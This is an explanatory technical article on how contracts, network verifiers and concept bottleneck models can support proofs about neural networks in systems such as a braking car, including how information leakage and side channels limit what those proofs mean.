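# Concept Bottlenecks, Symbolic Layers and Program Interfaces as Boundaries for Verifying Neural Networks

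## Contracts between a neural network and the rest of a system

Neural network verification is the study of how to prove that a trained network behaves as required. Testing checks a network's answers on some inputs, while a proof covers every input in a stated set. A network is a long chain of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear steps. Its numerical settings, called weights, come from training on examples rather than a programmer.

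Neural networks are usually part of larger systems. A camera network in a car passes its output to planning software, a language model sends a problem to a solver, and an ordinary program calls a classifier. In some of these systems, engineers have connected the network to the rest through variables whose names people understand, such as "red light present". They hope this lets them prove properties of the network and of the rest of the system separately. Whether this works depends on how much can be proved about a network and on what gives the names their meaning.

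### Specifications and contracts

A specification states precisely what a component or system must do, in a form that someone can prove or refute. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes specifications for networks as a precondition on the input, a call to the network, and a postcondition on the output. The specification holds if every input that meets the precondition leads to an output that meets the postcondition. An input that breaks this rule is a counterexample. For example, suppose a function adds 1 to its input, the precondition is that the input is at most 0.1, and the postcondition is that the result is at most 1. The specification is false because the input 0.1 gives 1.1.

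A contract at the boundary between two components is a pair (A, G), where A is what a component may assume about its inputs and G is what it then guarantees about its outputs. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines a component as implementing the contract if it satisfies A ⇒ G, and its surroundings as valid if they satisfy A. A component therefore has no obligation when its assumption fails. The standard theory, which *Pacti* (2023) sets out, also defines how to compose contracts, so an engineer can compute a specification for a whole system from the contracts of its parts. This specification leaves out variables that only connect the parts. For example, a car's specification can relate traffic lights to braking without including the message that the camera sends to the planner.

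The running example comes from Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*. A car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front:

red light ∨ car in front ⇒ brake

They add a common-sense rule that the car accelerates exactly when it does not brake. Four yes-or-no variables give 16 combinations, and five of them obey both rules. In four of these the car brakes, whatever the light and the traffic. In the fifth the road is clear and the car accelerates.

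Suppose a camera network reports the first two variables and a small planner sets the other two. The planner's contract assumes that the reports are true and guarantees that the car brakes if either report is positive. A programmer can prove this by checking four cases. The network's contract assumes that the image comes from a working front camera, in conditions the designers planned for, and guarantees that the two reports match the road. Making this contract precise is much harder than stating it in one sentence.

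### The same rule over pixels

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that safety requirements concern objects, their positions and how they move, while a network receives pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 255. Stating the braking rule directly over such lists would require a formula that is true of exactly the lists that show a red light, and nobody has one. *CAMUS* (2019), a paper on specifications for perception systems, points out that every such list is technically an image, but few of them make sense and no one can describe which ones do. Albarghouthi makes the related point that people use deep learning for these tasks because they cannot write the task down mathematically.

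Defining a concept by its parts still leaves the parts to be defined over pixels. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) defines a "pedestrian" as an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all connected. The logical formula is exact, but "leg" and "torso" are as hard to define over pixels as "pedestrian" was, which the paper calls a grounding problem. "Red light" has the same problem. It means a lit lamp in the red position of a signal that faces this lane, and every noun in that phrase needs its own definition in pixels.

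The requirement, stated in plain words, also leaves open whether a classifier should identify every object within range of the car's laser scanner or every object more than a certain number of pixels across. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) calls this the most basic question a specification has to settle. The paper also discusses the 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, involving an Uber test vehicle. Several sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the perception system did not classify the person consistently, so the vehicle could not predict where the person was going. The system would still have satisfied a contract that required only detection.

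For these reasons, Zheng and colleagues want an interface to specify not only an output format but also the vocabulary of objects, the coordinate systems, the units, the period for which a report is valid, its uncertainty, and the treatment of unknown cases. For "red light present", the contract would have to specify which light counts, what moment the variable describes, and what value it takes when a lorry blocks the view.

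### The rule of compositional proof

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write a complete system as W(S(N)). N is the network, S the conventional software around it and W a model of the physical world. To prove the system safe, one looks for a property P of the network such that both of these hold:

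P(N)

for every function f: P(f) ⇒ W(S(f)) is safe

It follows that W(S(N)) is safe, because N is one of the functions f. Splitting the proof this way is useful because each part can be proved with a suitable tool. P(N) contains nothing about roads or physics, so a specialised network verifier can check it. A person can prove the claim about every f, which doesn't involve the network's weights, in an interactive theorem prover, software that checks each step of a written proof with a small trusted core. If engineers retrain the network, they need to check only P again. Zheng and colleagues likewise argue that engineers need not prove the whole system again when an updated component still meets its contract.

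Daggitt and colleagues apply the rule to a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the sensor that measures the car's distance from the centre line is off by at most 0.25. At each step the network receives the current reading s and the previous reading r, and its output changes the car's sideways velocity. The property it must satisfy is:

if |s| ≤ 3.25 and |r| ≤ 3.25, then |N(s, r) + 2s − r| < 1.25

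So the network has to stay within 1.25 of the simple steering formula r − 2s. In the model, the next position is the old position plus the velocity plus the wind. Substituting the steering formula cancels the old position and velocity, leaving the latest change in the wind plus error terms. The change in the wind contributes at most 1, the two sensor errors at most 0.75 (one of them counts double), and the network's departure from the formula less than 1.25. These add up to less than 3, so a car that starts at rest on the centre line in still air always stays within 3 units of it. Its next sensor reading then stays within 3.25, as the network's contract assumes for the following step. Since this holds at every step, the proof covers a drive of any length.

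Other tools analyse the network and the physics together. Daggitt and colleagues note that such tools usually give guarantees only for a limited period, and that their performance falls quickly as the period lengthens or the system grows.

The compositional rule can be used only if we can find a P that is strong enough to make the system safe, weak enough for the trained network to satisfy, and simple enough for a verifier to accept. For most tools, that means a range for each output or a set of linear inequalities. The crosswind car has such a P because the network's inputs are already distances from the centre line. For the camera network, the natural P is "reports a red light whenever there is one", but nobody can write that as a condition on pixels.

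### What network verifiers prove

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) explains that most verifiers decide statements of the form "for every input x that meets a precondition, the output f(x) meets a postcondition". This form is especially well suited to the oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, whose networks use five measured quantities, such as distance, angle and speed, to advise an aircraft how to avoid another. One property requires that the network not report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This is the same type of rule as the braking rule. The system's designers could turn it into ranges on five numbers because each number already had a meaning.

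The usual goal in verifying an image network is a robustness certificate, a proof that the network gives the same class to every image x′ within a distance ε of a correctly classified image x, written ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε. A verifier can prove this by showing that the score of the correct class stays above every other score throughout that region. If distance is the largest change in any colour value, ε = 2/255 lets each value move by up to two steps on the 0-to-255 scale, a difference that is hard to see. Cordeiro and colleagues report that, for a small image network, this one-line formula grew to a couple of thousand lines in the standard query language of the time.

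Such a certificate does not cover a second photograph of the same junction taken a metre further on. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the set of realistic inputs usually has no precise definition, so specifications approximate it with small regions around the training images. Robustness is therefore too weak to serve as P in the compositional rule for the braking car. A network can be stable around each of ten thousand photographs and still miss the light in the next one. The rule proves only that the car brakes for every image within ε of these particular red-light photographs, and the proof depends on someone having labelled them correctly.

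### Exact solvers and bound propagation

Verifiers use exact solving, bound propagation or a mixture of the two. A single neuron illustrates the difference. A typical neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies ReLU, which replaces any negative number with 0. Suppose the sum is 2a − 3b, where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3.

- The sum is smallest when a is lowest and b is highest: 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1.
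- It is largest when a is highest and b is lowest: 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9.
- ReLU turns −0.1 into 0 and leaves 0.9 alone, so the output lies between 0 and 0.9.

Bound propagation computes a range of possible values for every neuron, layer by layer, using each layer's ranges to compute the next layer's. If the lowest possible final score for "red light" exceeds the highest possible final score for "no red light", the proof is complete. This takes little more computation than running the network.

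Interval arithmetic can return ranges that are too wide. Albarghouthi gives the example of a network that adds x to −x, so its output is always 0. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic returns a range from −1 to 1 because it treats the two terms as unrelated. A network may therefore be robust even when this method fails to prove it. More elaborate methods track how each value depends on shared inputs. They return exactly 0 in this example but require more computation.

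An exact solver encodes the whole network and the property as constraints and searches for a counterexample. Given enough time, it either finds one or proves that none exists. The solver has to consider two cases for each ReLU. In the neuron above, the sum may be positive and pass through unchanged, or negative and become 0. With k such neurons there can be 2^k combinations. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. In 2021 Albarghouthi put the limit of this approach at around a hundred thousand ReLUs.

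The two approaches combine well. If bound propagation shows that a neuron's sum is always positive or always negative, that neuron needs no case split. If the range crosses zero, the verifier can split the problem in two, compute tighter bounds for each half, and repeat until every part has an answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading tools at the field's annual competition use this method, called branch and bound. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters and took images of 150,528 values, although some of the tasks on that network let only a single pixel change.

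The share of images that receive a certificate can be lower than the 94 per cent success rate on competition problems. The competition report also gives results for networks trained to be easy to certify. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one such network classified 84 per cent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66 per cent at ε = 2/255. At ε = 8/255, a network of the same design reached 57 per cent accuracy, with 35 per cent of images certified. Widening the network for the smaller ε raised its accuracy to 85 per cent but lowered the certified share to 60 per cent. Part of that drop is due to timeouts rather than a lack of robustness, because the verifier reached no answer within 1,000 seconds on 14 per cent of the images.

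Verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one wrong answer or omitted a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN did so once. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require tools to produce a proof whenever they declare a property true.

### Where the network meets named variables

Engineers have placed the boundary between network and system at several points. In the braking car the main options would look like this:

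- Concepts inside the model. A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts such as "red light present" and computes its final answer from those predictions. The braking rule then applies to the step from concepts to answer.
- Constraints on the output. A final layer corrects the network's output so that it always satisfies a stated rule, for instance that the car never brakes and accelerates at once.
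- A formal problem for another program. The network describes the scene and the goal in a formal language, and a planner searches for a course of action or a checker tests one that the network proposes.
- A function call. Ordinary code calls the network to ask whether the light is red and acts on the reply, and the proof about the code relies on a stated property of that call.

For each contract, one has to ask what the proof establishes, which variables it covers, and what gives those variables their meaning. The answers can differ within one system. "Brake" gets its meaning from the wiring, because a signal on that wire applies the brakes. "Red light present" is a number computed by a network and connected to actual traffic lights only through training.

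Manginas and colleagues verify an example in which two networks receive the same dashboard image. One detects the light and the car in front, the other chooses between braking and accelerating, and the braking rule links their outputs. If the detector misses a red light and the other network chooses to accelerate, the rule still holds. A proof that the rule holds for all small changes to the image therefore shows that the two networks' outputs are consistent with each other. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the car stops at red lights.

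Researchers have looked for a firmer way than labels to define the concepts a contract names. *CAMUS* proposes using a simulator, where the scene's parameters define whether a pedestrian is present. One can then check whether a network avoids every pedestrian the simulator can draw, though the result applies only to simulated pedestrians. The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes a proposal that uses other networks to define the concepts. For the rule that a car always stops at a stop sign, one network determines whether a stop sign is present, and the verifier checks that the controller slows down whenever that network detects one. A benchmark in the 2026 competition similarly uses one network to draw a road scene with a vehicle at a given distance and a second network to estimate the distance from the picture. The verifier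 checks that the two distances stay close, so the meaning of "distance" depends on what the drawing network learned.

Each proposal makes the statement precise enough to prove, but someone must still show that the simulator or the stand-in network matches real road conditions. A mismatch may not be visible at the interface. Zheng and colleagues warn that an error in translating perception into symbols can satisfy the interface's syntax and still invalidate later reasoning. For example, a false "no red light" has the same format as a true one, so a planner that has been proved correct will still accelerate when it receives the false one.

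## Concept bottleneck models and what can be proved about them

A concept bottleneck model, which computes its answer from its own concept predictions, has the form

f(g(x))

where x is the input, g is the concept encoder and f is the label predictor. In the braking car, g would turn a camera image into a few numbers, one of them for "red light present", and f would turn those numbers into a choice between braking and accelerating. The image can affect the choice only by changing the numbers.

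*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name and its usual form. The paper cites earlier systems, from 2009, that recognised faces and animals by predicting attributes first, and that end-to-end networks later overtook in accuracy. Its contribution was a simple way to convert an existing network. An engineer resizes one layer to have one neuron per concept, and adds a term to the training objective that penalises any difference between a neuron's value and the true value of its concept. People must annotate the training examples with concept values, but the finished model needs only the raw input.

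A network can also predict the concepts and the label separately from the same hidden layers. Changing a concept prediction then does not affect the label, so there is no function from concepts to label to prove anything about. In a bottleneck model, f is that function, and one can study it without g.

### Training the two parts

Each training example consists of an input x, its true concepts c and its true label y. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using them:

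- Independent training fits g to predict c from x, and separately fits f to predict y from the true concepts.
- Sequential training fits g first, freezes it, and then fits f to predict y from g's outputs.
- Joint training fits both at once, minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error. A large λ favours accurate concepts. As λ approaches 0 the model becomes an ordinary network, and nothing ties its neurons to their names.

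An independently trained f learns only from true concept values, but in use it receives g's imperfect predictions. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes this mismatch as the trade-off for keeping the concepts closest to their human meaning. Sequential training removes the mismatch because f can adapt to g's typical errors. But f is then fitted to one encoder, so replacing g may require retraining f and repeating any proof about it. Joint training also lets the concepts change in whatever way helps predict the label.

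### The knee and bird datasets

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. In one, the model graded the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, that radiologists had graded for each X-ray. The encoder was a standard image network, and f was a small network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons.

The other task is to identify bird species in CUB, a dataset that later work on concept bottlenecks uses very widely. Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers labelled each photograph with 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options.

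These labels were noisy. Some workers called a belly red where others called it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", they gave that label to every crow. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112 concepts. For this task f was a single linear layer, so each species' score was a weighted sum of the concept values plus a constant.

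Because of the vote, each concept now describes the species rather than the bird in the photograph. "Black wings" can therefore be marked true for a photograph where the wings are hidden, or for a female whose wings are brown. The vote also leaves at most 200 different concept vectors in the training data, one per species, and an independently trained f learns only from those. The encoder gets about 3.4 per cent of the concepts wrong on test photographs, or nearly four of the 112 on average, so f will often receive vectors that were not in its training data.

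### Soft and hard concepts

For each concept, an encoder usually computes a logit, a score that can be any real number. The sigmoid function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^−ℓ) converts a logit ℓ into a probability. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, and a logit of 3 becomes about 0.95.

A model with soft concepts passes these real numbers to f, while one with hard concepts passes only zeros and ones, most simply by rounding each probability. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead keep the encoder's uncertainty. They treat the probabilities as describing a random vector of zeros and ones, run f on samples of that vector, and average the resulting label probabilities.

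Soft concepts often give more accurate labels, partly because of leakage, in which their exact values carry information about the label that the true concepts do not contain. The choice between soft and hard concepts also determines which inputs a proof about f has to cover. Koh and colleagues passed logits to f in their sequential and joint bird models, so f's inputs had no fixed upper or lower limit.

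### Interventions

In an intervention, a person who sees that the model has a concept wrong replaces that prediction and lets f compute a new answer. A radiologist might decide that an apparent bone spur is a flaw in the image, set that concept to "absent", and see whether the predicted grade falls. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that people can also use interventions to supply hints, such as a finding the radiologist already knows about before the model processes the X-ray.

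Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing predicted concept values with the annotated ones. On the knee task, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. The independently trained model did best when all ten concepts were replaced and slightly worse than the others when none were, as expected, since its f had learned from true values. With a λ of 0.01, a jointly trained knee model got slightly worse after the corrections. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) likewise reports that supplying all the true concepts raised accuracy in several designs, including one with hard concepts, but sharply lowered it in a label-free model, whose concept labels come from an automatic pipeline. So an f can be accurate in normal use without using a concept value in the way the concept's name suggests.

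Interventions are awkward when f takes logits. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) note in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that setting a concept to exactly 1 requires an infinite logit. In the bird models, Koh and colleagues worked around this by setting the logit to the concept's 95th percentile over the training data for "present" and its 5th percentile for "absent". This can fail for rare concepts. If only 3 per cent of training images show a red light and the encoder ranks them all above the rest, the 95th percentile is the score of an image without a red light. The rarest concepts kept in CUB occur in 5 per cent of the species, which is right at the threshold for this problem.

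Connecting f to probabilities avoids the problem. When Koh and colleagues did this in a joint bird model, interventions worked better, but the error rate without them rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent.

### Checking every case

The label predictor is far smaller than the encoder. In the bird model, the encoder g takes a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers, while the label predictor f takes 112.

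Suppose the braking car's encoder predicts three concepts: red (a red light is present), car (there is a car in front) and clear (the road ahead is clear). The label predictor computes a brake score and an accelerate score and picks the larger. Their difference is

4·red + 3·car − 2·clear − 1

and the car brakes when this is positive. With hard concepts there are eight cases:

| red | car | clear | brake score minus accelerate score |
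|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

All four cases with red = 1 have a positive difference, which proves that f brakes for a reported red light. The other half of the braking rule, that the car brakes when there is a car in front, fails in one case. The scores tie when the encoder reports a car in front and a clear road but no red light.

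Each additional yes-or-no concept doubles the number of cases to check. Ten concepts have 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly. The 112 bird concepts have 2^112 combinations, about 5 × 10^33, which would take more than 10^17 years to check at a billion per second. One could check only the 200 vectors that belong to actual species, but the encoder's errors would often give f a vector outside that list.

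### Bounding a linear label predictor

If f is linear, a formula replaces this enumeration and also covers soft concepts. Fernandes and Rocha (2026) give it in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* for a score w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ + b, where each concept cᵢ lies between known bounds lᵢ and uᵢ. The score is lowest when each concept with a positive weight takes its lowest value, lᵢ, and each concept with a negative weight takes its highest, uᵢ. A concept with a fixed value keeps it. Bound propagation uses the same calculation for a single neuron's sum. For 112 concepts this takes 112 multiplications, even though the range contains infinitely many points.

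In the braking example, let every concept lie between 0 and 1, and fix red at 1. The minimum has car = 0 and clear = 1:

4 − 2 − 1 = 1

This is positive, so f brakes whatever the other two concepts are. Now fix red at 0.6. The minimum becomes

2.4 − 2 − 1 = −0.6

and the proof fails. For a general value of red the minimum is 4·red − 3, which is positive only when red is above 0.75.

The ranges computed for a deep network can be wider than the true ranges, as in Albarghouthi's example of adding x to −x, but the range computed for a linear score is exact. The failed proof at 0.6 therefore corresponds to a real counterexample, since f accelerates when red = 0.6, car = 0 and clear = 1.

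The bound is exact only if the two scores are subtracted before it is computed. Suppose the brake score is 5·red + 3·car − clear and the accelerate score is red + clear + 1, which gives the same difference as before. Let red lie between 0.8 and 1. The brake score can be as low as 3 and the accelerate score as high as 3, so comparing their ranges does not prove that the brake score is always higher. But the difference is at least 0.2, which does prove it. The comparison of ranges fails because it pairs a brake score at red = 0.8 with an accelerate score at red = 1, and red cannot have both values at once. Proving that the bird model always prefers one species under some condition requires bounding 199 differences, one for each other species, which takes about 22,000 multiplications.

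Fernandes and Rocha use the same arithmetic to find the smallest set of input values that guarantees a decision. For the car, red = 1 is enough by itself. If there is no red light, car = 1 is not enough, but car = 1 together with clear = 0 is. On an image task with 784 inputs, finding such a set took an average of 23 milliseconds per image on an ordinary computer.

### The range in the contract

"f brakes when there is a red light" is therefore incomplete as a contract. A usable version is:

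- Assume that red is above 0.75 and at most 1, and that car and clear lie between 0 and 1.
- Guarantee that the brake score exceeds the accelerate score.

If an engineer checks the eight hard cases but then runs the model with soft concepts, the proof covers inputs that f may rarely receive. The same encoder output can also lead to different decisions depending on how the system passes it to f. Suppose the encoder is certain that the road is clear and no car is in front, and is unsure only about the light. If the system rounds the concepts, it brakes once the probability of a red light passes 0.5. With soft concepts, the threshold is 0.75. If the system averages f's outputs over hard vectors, as Havasi and colleagues do, and f converts the score difference into a probability with the sigmoid function, the threshold is about 0.66.

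The engineer can also change f. Raising the constant from −1 to −0.5 lowers the soft threshold to 0.625 and breaks the tie between "car in front" and "road clear" in favour of braking, but the car then brakes more often when the light is green.

A stronger assumption could also resolve the tie. A road with a car in front is not clear, so the contract could require that car + clear be at most 1. The minimum for a given value of car is then 5·car − 3, and f always brakes when car is above 0.6. However, the encoder then has to guarantee that relation. Havasi and colleagues point out that the usual encoder predicts each concept separately and cannot represent that two concepts exclude each other, so it may give both a substantial probability.

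If f takes logits instead of sigmoid outputs, the contract has to bound them, because a weighted sum may have no minimum when an input is unbounded. The engineer can clip every logit to a stated interval before it reaches f, then use the same formula with that interval.

### Label predictors made of rules

Many recent models still have a linear label predictor. *AnyBottle* (2026), which builds small sets of concepts without human annotation, uses one and suggests logical rules as a possible replacement. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) had already introduced a rule-based predictor, and it argues that a neural label predictor rules out formal verification before deployment. But exact solvers can handle a small neural predictor such as the knee model's f, which has ten inputs and 100 hidden neurons. That predictor still has no rules that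 a person can read.

Their model learns a list of rules during training, each a combination of required and forbidden concepts. For each input, a neural selector picks one rule, and the model predicts the label if the concepts satisfy it. The selector takes the image itself as input, so the design has a side channel. The proof accounts for this by covering every rule the selector could pick.

A property can be proved only if it holds whichever rule the selector picks. Suppose "brake" has two rules, "red" and "car". The property "if red, then brake" fails, because the selector might pick the rule "car" for an image with a red light and no car. Suppose instead that the model predicts whether to accelerate, and every rule for "accelerate" requires that "red" be false. Then no choice of rule can produce "accelerate" when "red" is true. If the car brakes whenever it does not accelerate, it will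 brake whenever "red" is true. Debot and colleagues proved a property of this form on a dataset of celebrity faces. They checked all 4,096 assignments of 12 concepts and showed that their model never predicts wavy hair when the concept "bald" is true. Any such proof would fail if a single rule were true for every assignment, and the training method does not prevent this.

*Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) extends the method to models that also use rules to predict some concepts from others. One can then check a constraint on the concepts as well as the label, for instance that a bird with black wings never has white wings and is never a pigeon. For the car, this could prove that "car in front" and "road clear" are never both true.

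### What the theorem leaves out

The result about the linear predictor f is that it outputs "brake" whenever the numbers red, car and clear satisfy 0.75 < red ≤ 1, 0 ≤ car ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ clear ≤ 1. This doesn't refer to images, traffic lights or the encoder g, so it would remain true even if g returned red = 0 for every photograph.

According to *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026), a core limitation of concept bottleneck models is that people cannot verify that the learned concepts match their intended meaning. The paper's method ties each concept to example images that a person can inspect. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) makes a similar criticism for medical images and links each concept to a region of the picture. Both methods let a person look at the evidence, which is what "verifiable" means in these titles,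 but neither proves that the encoder is right about a new image.

Interventions are an exception because a person supplies the concept's true value. If a passenger sees a red light and sets red to 1, the minimum of 1 guarantees that f brakes, whatever g outputs for the other two concepts. This holds when f takes probabilities, but if f takes logits, the engineer has to prove the bound at the number the intervention inserts.

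## Information leakage through and around the concepts

People will read the theorem about the braking car's label predictor as a statement about traffic lights. That reading is correct only if the numbers red, car and clear encode only the concepts they are named after, and the output depends only on those numbers. Either condition can fail even when the encoder predicts every concept correctly.

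### Leakage in bits

Mutual information measures how much one quantity tells us about another. Its unit is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The uncertainty about a label Y is its entropy,

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where p(y) is the share of images with label y. H(Y | C) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the concept C. The mutual information is the difference:

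I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Suppose the car accelerates if there is no red light, brakes gently if a red light is far away and brakes hard if one is near. The only concept is "red light present". Half the images show no red light, a quarter show a distant one and a quarter show a near one, so H(Y) is 1.5 bits. The true concept determines the label for images without a red light and leaves one bit of uncertainty for the others. H(Y | C) is therefore 0.5 bits, and I(C; Y) is 1 bit.

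Now suppose the encoder outputs 0.01 for no red light, 0.80 for a distant one and 0.99 for a near one. The predicted concept Ĉ then determines the label completely, so I(Ĉ; Y) is 1.5 bits. When a red light is present, the choice between 0.80 and 0.99 carries one extra bit, which encodes whether the light is distant or near. Both values round to "present", and the encoder's rounded predictions are correct for every image.

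Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two forms of leakage by comparing predicted concepts with true ones:

- Task leakage: I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). The predicted concept says more about the label than the true concept does.
- Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). Two predicted concepts say more about each other than the true ones do.

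As an example of inter-concept leakage, suppose red lights and cars in front each occur in half the images, independently. If the model's predicted value for a red light that is present is 0.99 when a car is in front and 0.80 when there is no car, the predictions for the two concepts have half a bit of mutual information, even though the true concepts have none.

The definitions compare amounts of information, regardless of what the information means. An encoder for the concept "red light" that returned 0 for every red light and 1 for every other image would show no leakage, so these measures cannot detect concepts learned with swapped meanings.

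### How the extra information gets in

Leakage can occur even when the encoder has never seen the task labels. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder to predict whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using images that contained neither. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two soft values. The true concepts are useless for this task, so accuracy should have been 50 per cent, but it was 69 per cent. They attribute this to the soft value reflecting how far an image lies from the encoder's boundary between "present" and "absent", which preserves some information about where the image lies relative to others. A nearby traffic light could score higher than a distant one because it fills more of the picture.

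Joint training encourages leakage because extra information in the concept values lowers the label error. Parisini and colleagues trained models on a label that is true when either of two concepts is true, as in the braking rule. When the concept error had a weight of only 0.01, the predicted values of one concept followed the label more closely than they followed the concept. In the braking example, the predicted value of "red" would then be high for a green light with a car in front, so it would mean something close to "brake".

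An incomplete concept set strengthens the incentive. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label was true when at least two of three independent quantities were positive, and the model had concepts for only two of them. They scored each model by the probability that it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one. A network given the two true concepts scored 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck model scored 0.999, so its two soft values must also have carried information about the third quantity.

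Parisini and colleagues found more leakage with incomplete concept sets in 14 of 15 comparisons, and more in 7 of 9 comparisons where the label predictor was linear but the true relation between concepts and label was not. Linear label predictors are the easiest to verify, but if one is too simple for the task, training moves the missing computation into the concept values, which a proof about the predictor does not cover. Increasing the weight on the concept error reduced leakage but did not eliminate it.

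Concept embedding models pass a vector for each concept instead of a single number. Parisini and colleagues report that removing up to 90 per cent of the annotated concepts on CUB left the models' accuracy essentially unchanged. The vectors evidently carry most of the information that the missing concepts would have provided to the predictor. Espinosa Zarlenga defends some leakage as useful, but even useful leakage changes what a proof about the concepts means.

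### Why rounding may not end it

Rounding turns both 0.80 and 0.99 into 1, which removes the extra bit. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), models with soft concepts reached high accuracy on synthetic data whose concepts carry no information about the label, and hard concepts reduced accuracy to about 0.5, the same as guessing.

Researchers disagree about whether hard concepts can leak, partly because they define leakage differently. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the label that soft values contain and hard values lack, so a model that passes only hard values has no leakage. Parisini and colleagues likewise treat independently trained hard models as free of leakage by definition.

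However, if we compare hard predictions with the true concepts, the errors can carry extra information. Suppose no image in a dataset shows a car in front, but the encoder reports one whenever a red light is near. Its false reports then reveal the light's distance. An encoder that makes no errors cannot leak information this way, because its output equals the true concepts, and a low error rate limits how much can leak. But in the bird model of Koh and colleagues, with 112 concepts and an error rate of 3.4 per cent, the pattern of errors could still hold up to about 24 bits, and naming one of 200 species takes fewer than eight. Errors in practice may carry far less, but the error rate alone does not rule out leakage on this scale.

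Mahinpei and colleagues found a related effect with meaningless yes-or-no concepts. A modest number of them, drawn at random, captured more information about the digit images than one might expect.

Averaging predictions over random hard vectors, as Havasi and colleagues do, can also bring the leakage back. If the encoder assigns 0.80 to a single concept, the predictor f receives only 0 or 1, but its average output is 0.80·f(1) + 0.20·f(0). The final output can therefore still differ between encoder values of 0.80 and 0.99.

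### Three effects on a proof

A proof over the full range of soft values stays valid under leakage because it is a statement about numbers, but the meaning of its variables changes. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts do not show, so training may encode that information in the value for tumour grade. A proof that the model never recommends surgery when the grade value is below 0.4 would still be correct, but a value below 0.4 may reflect the spread of the cancer as well as a low grade. A doctor who corrects the grade also unknowingly overwrites the hidden information.

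If an engineer has checked only 0 and 1, the proof may not cover the values that occur. Take the car with three options and a linear predictor with these scores:

- accelerate: 0
- brake gently: 10·red − 5
- brake hard: 30·red − 23

At red = 0 the car accelerates, and at red = 1 it brakes hard, by 7 to 5. But the leaky encoder outputs 0.80 for every distant red light, and at that value gentle braking wins by 3 to 1. Checking only 0 and 1 to prove that the car never brakes gently therefore gives the wrong answer for a quarter of the images, although every rounded concept is correct. Checking the whole range from 0 to 1 would have found the error.

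A side channel causes a different failure, because the output then depends on something that the proof leaves out. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe a large family of designs in this way: one function computes the concepts c from the image, another computes extra information z from the same image, and the label predictor receives both. Suppose an engineer adds such a z to the earlier braking score:

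4·red + 3·car − 2·clear − 1 + z

Without z, the lowest score at red = 1 is 1, so the car always brakes. If z can fall to −1.5, the car may accelerate even when the encoder detects a red light with full confidence, and the proof over the concepts does not cover this case.

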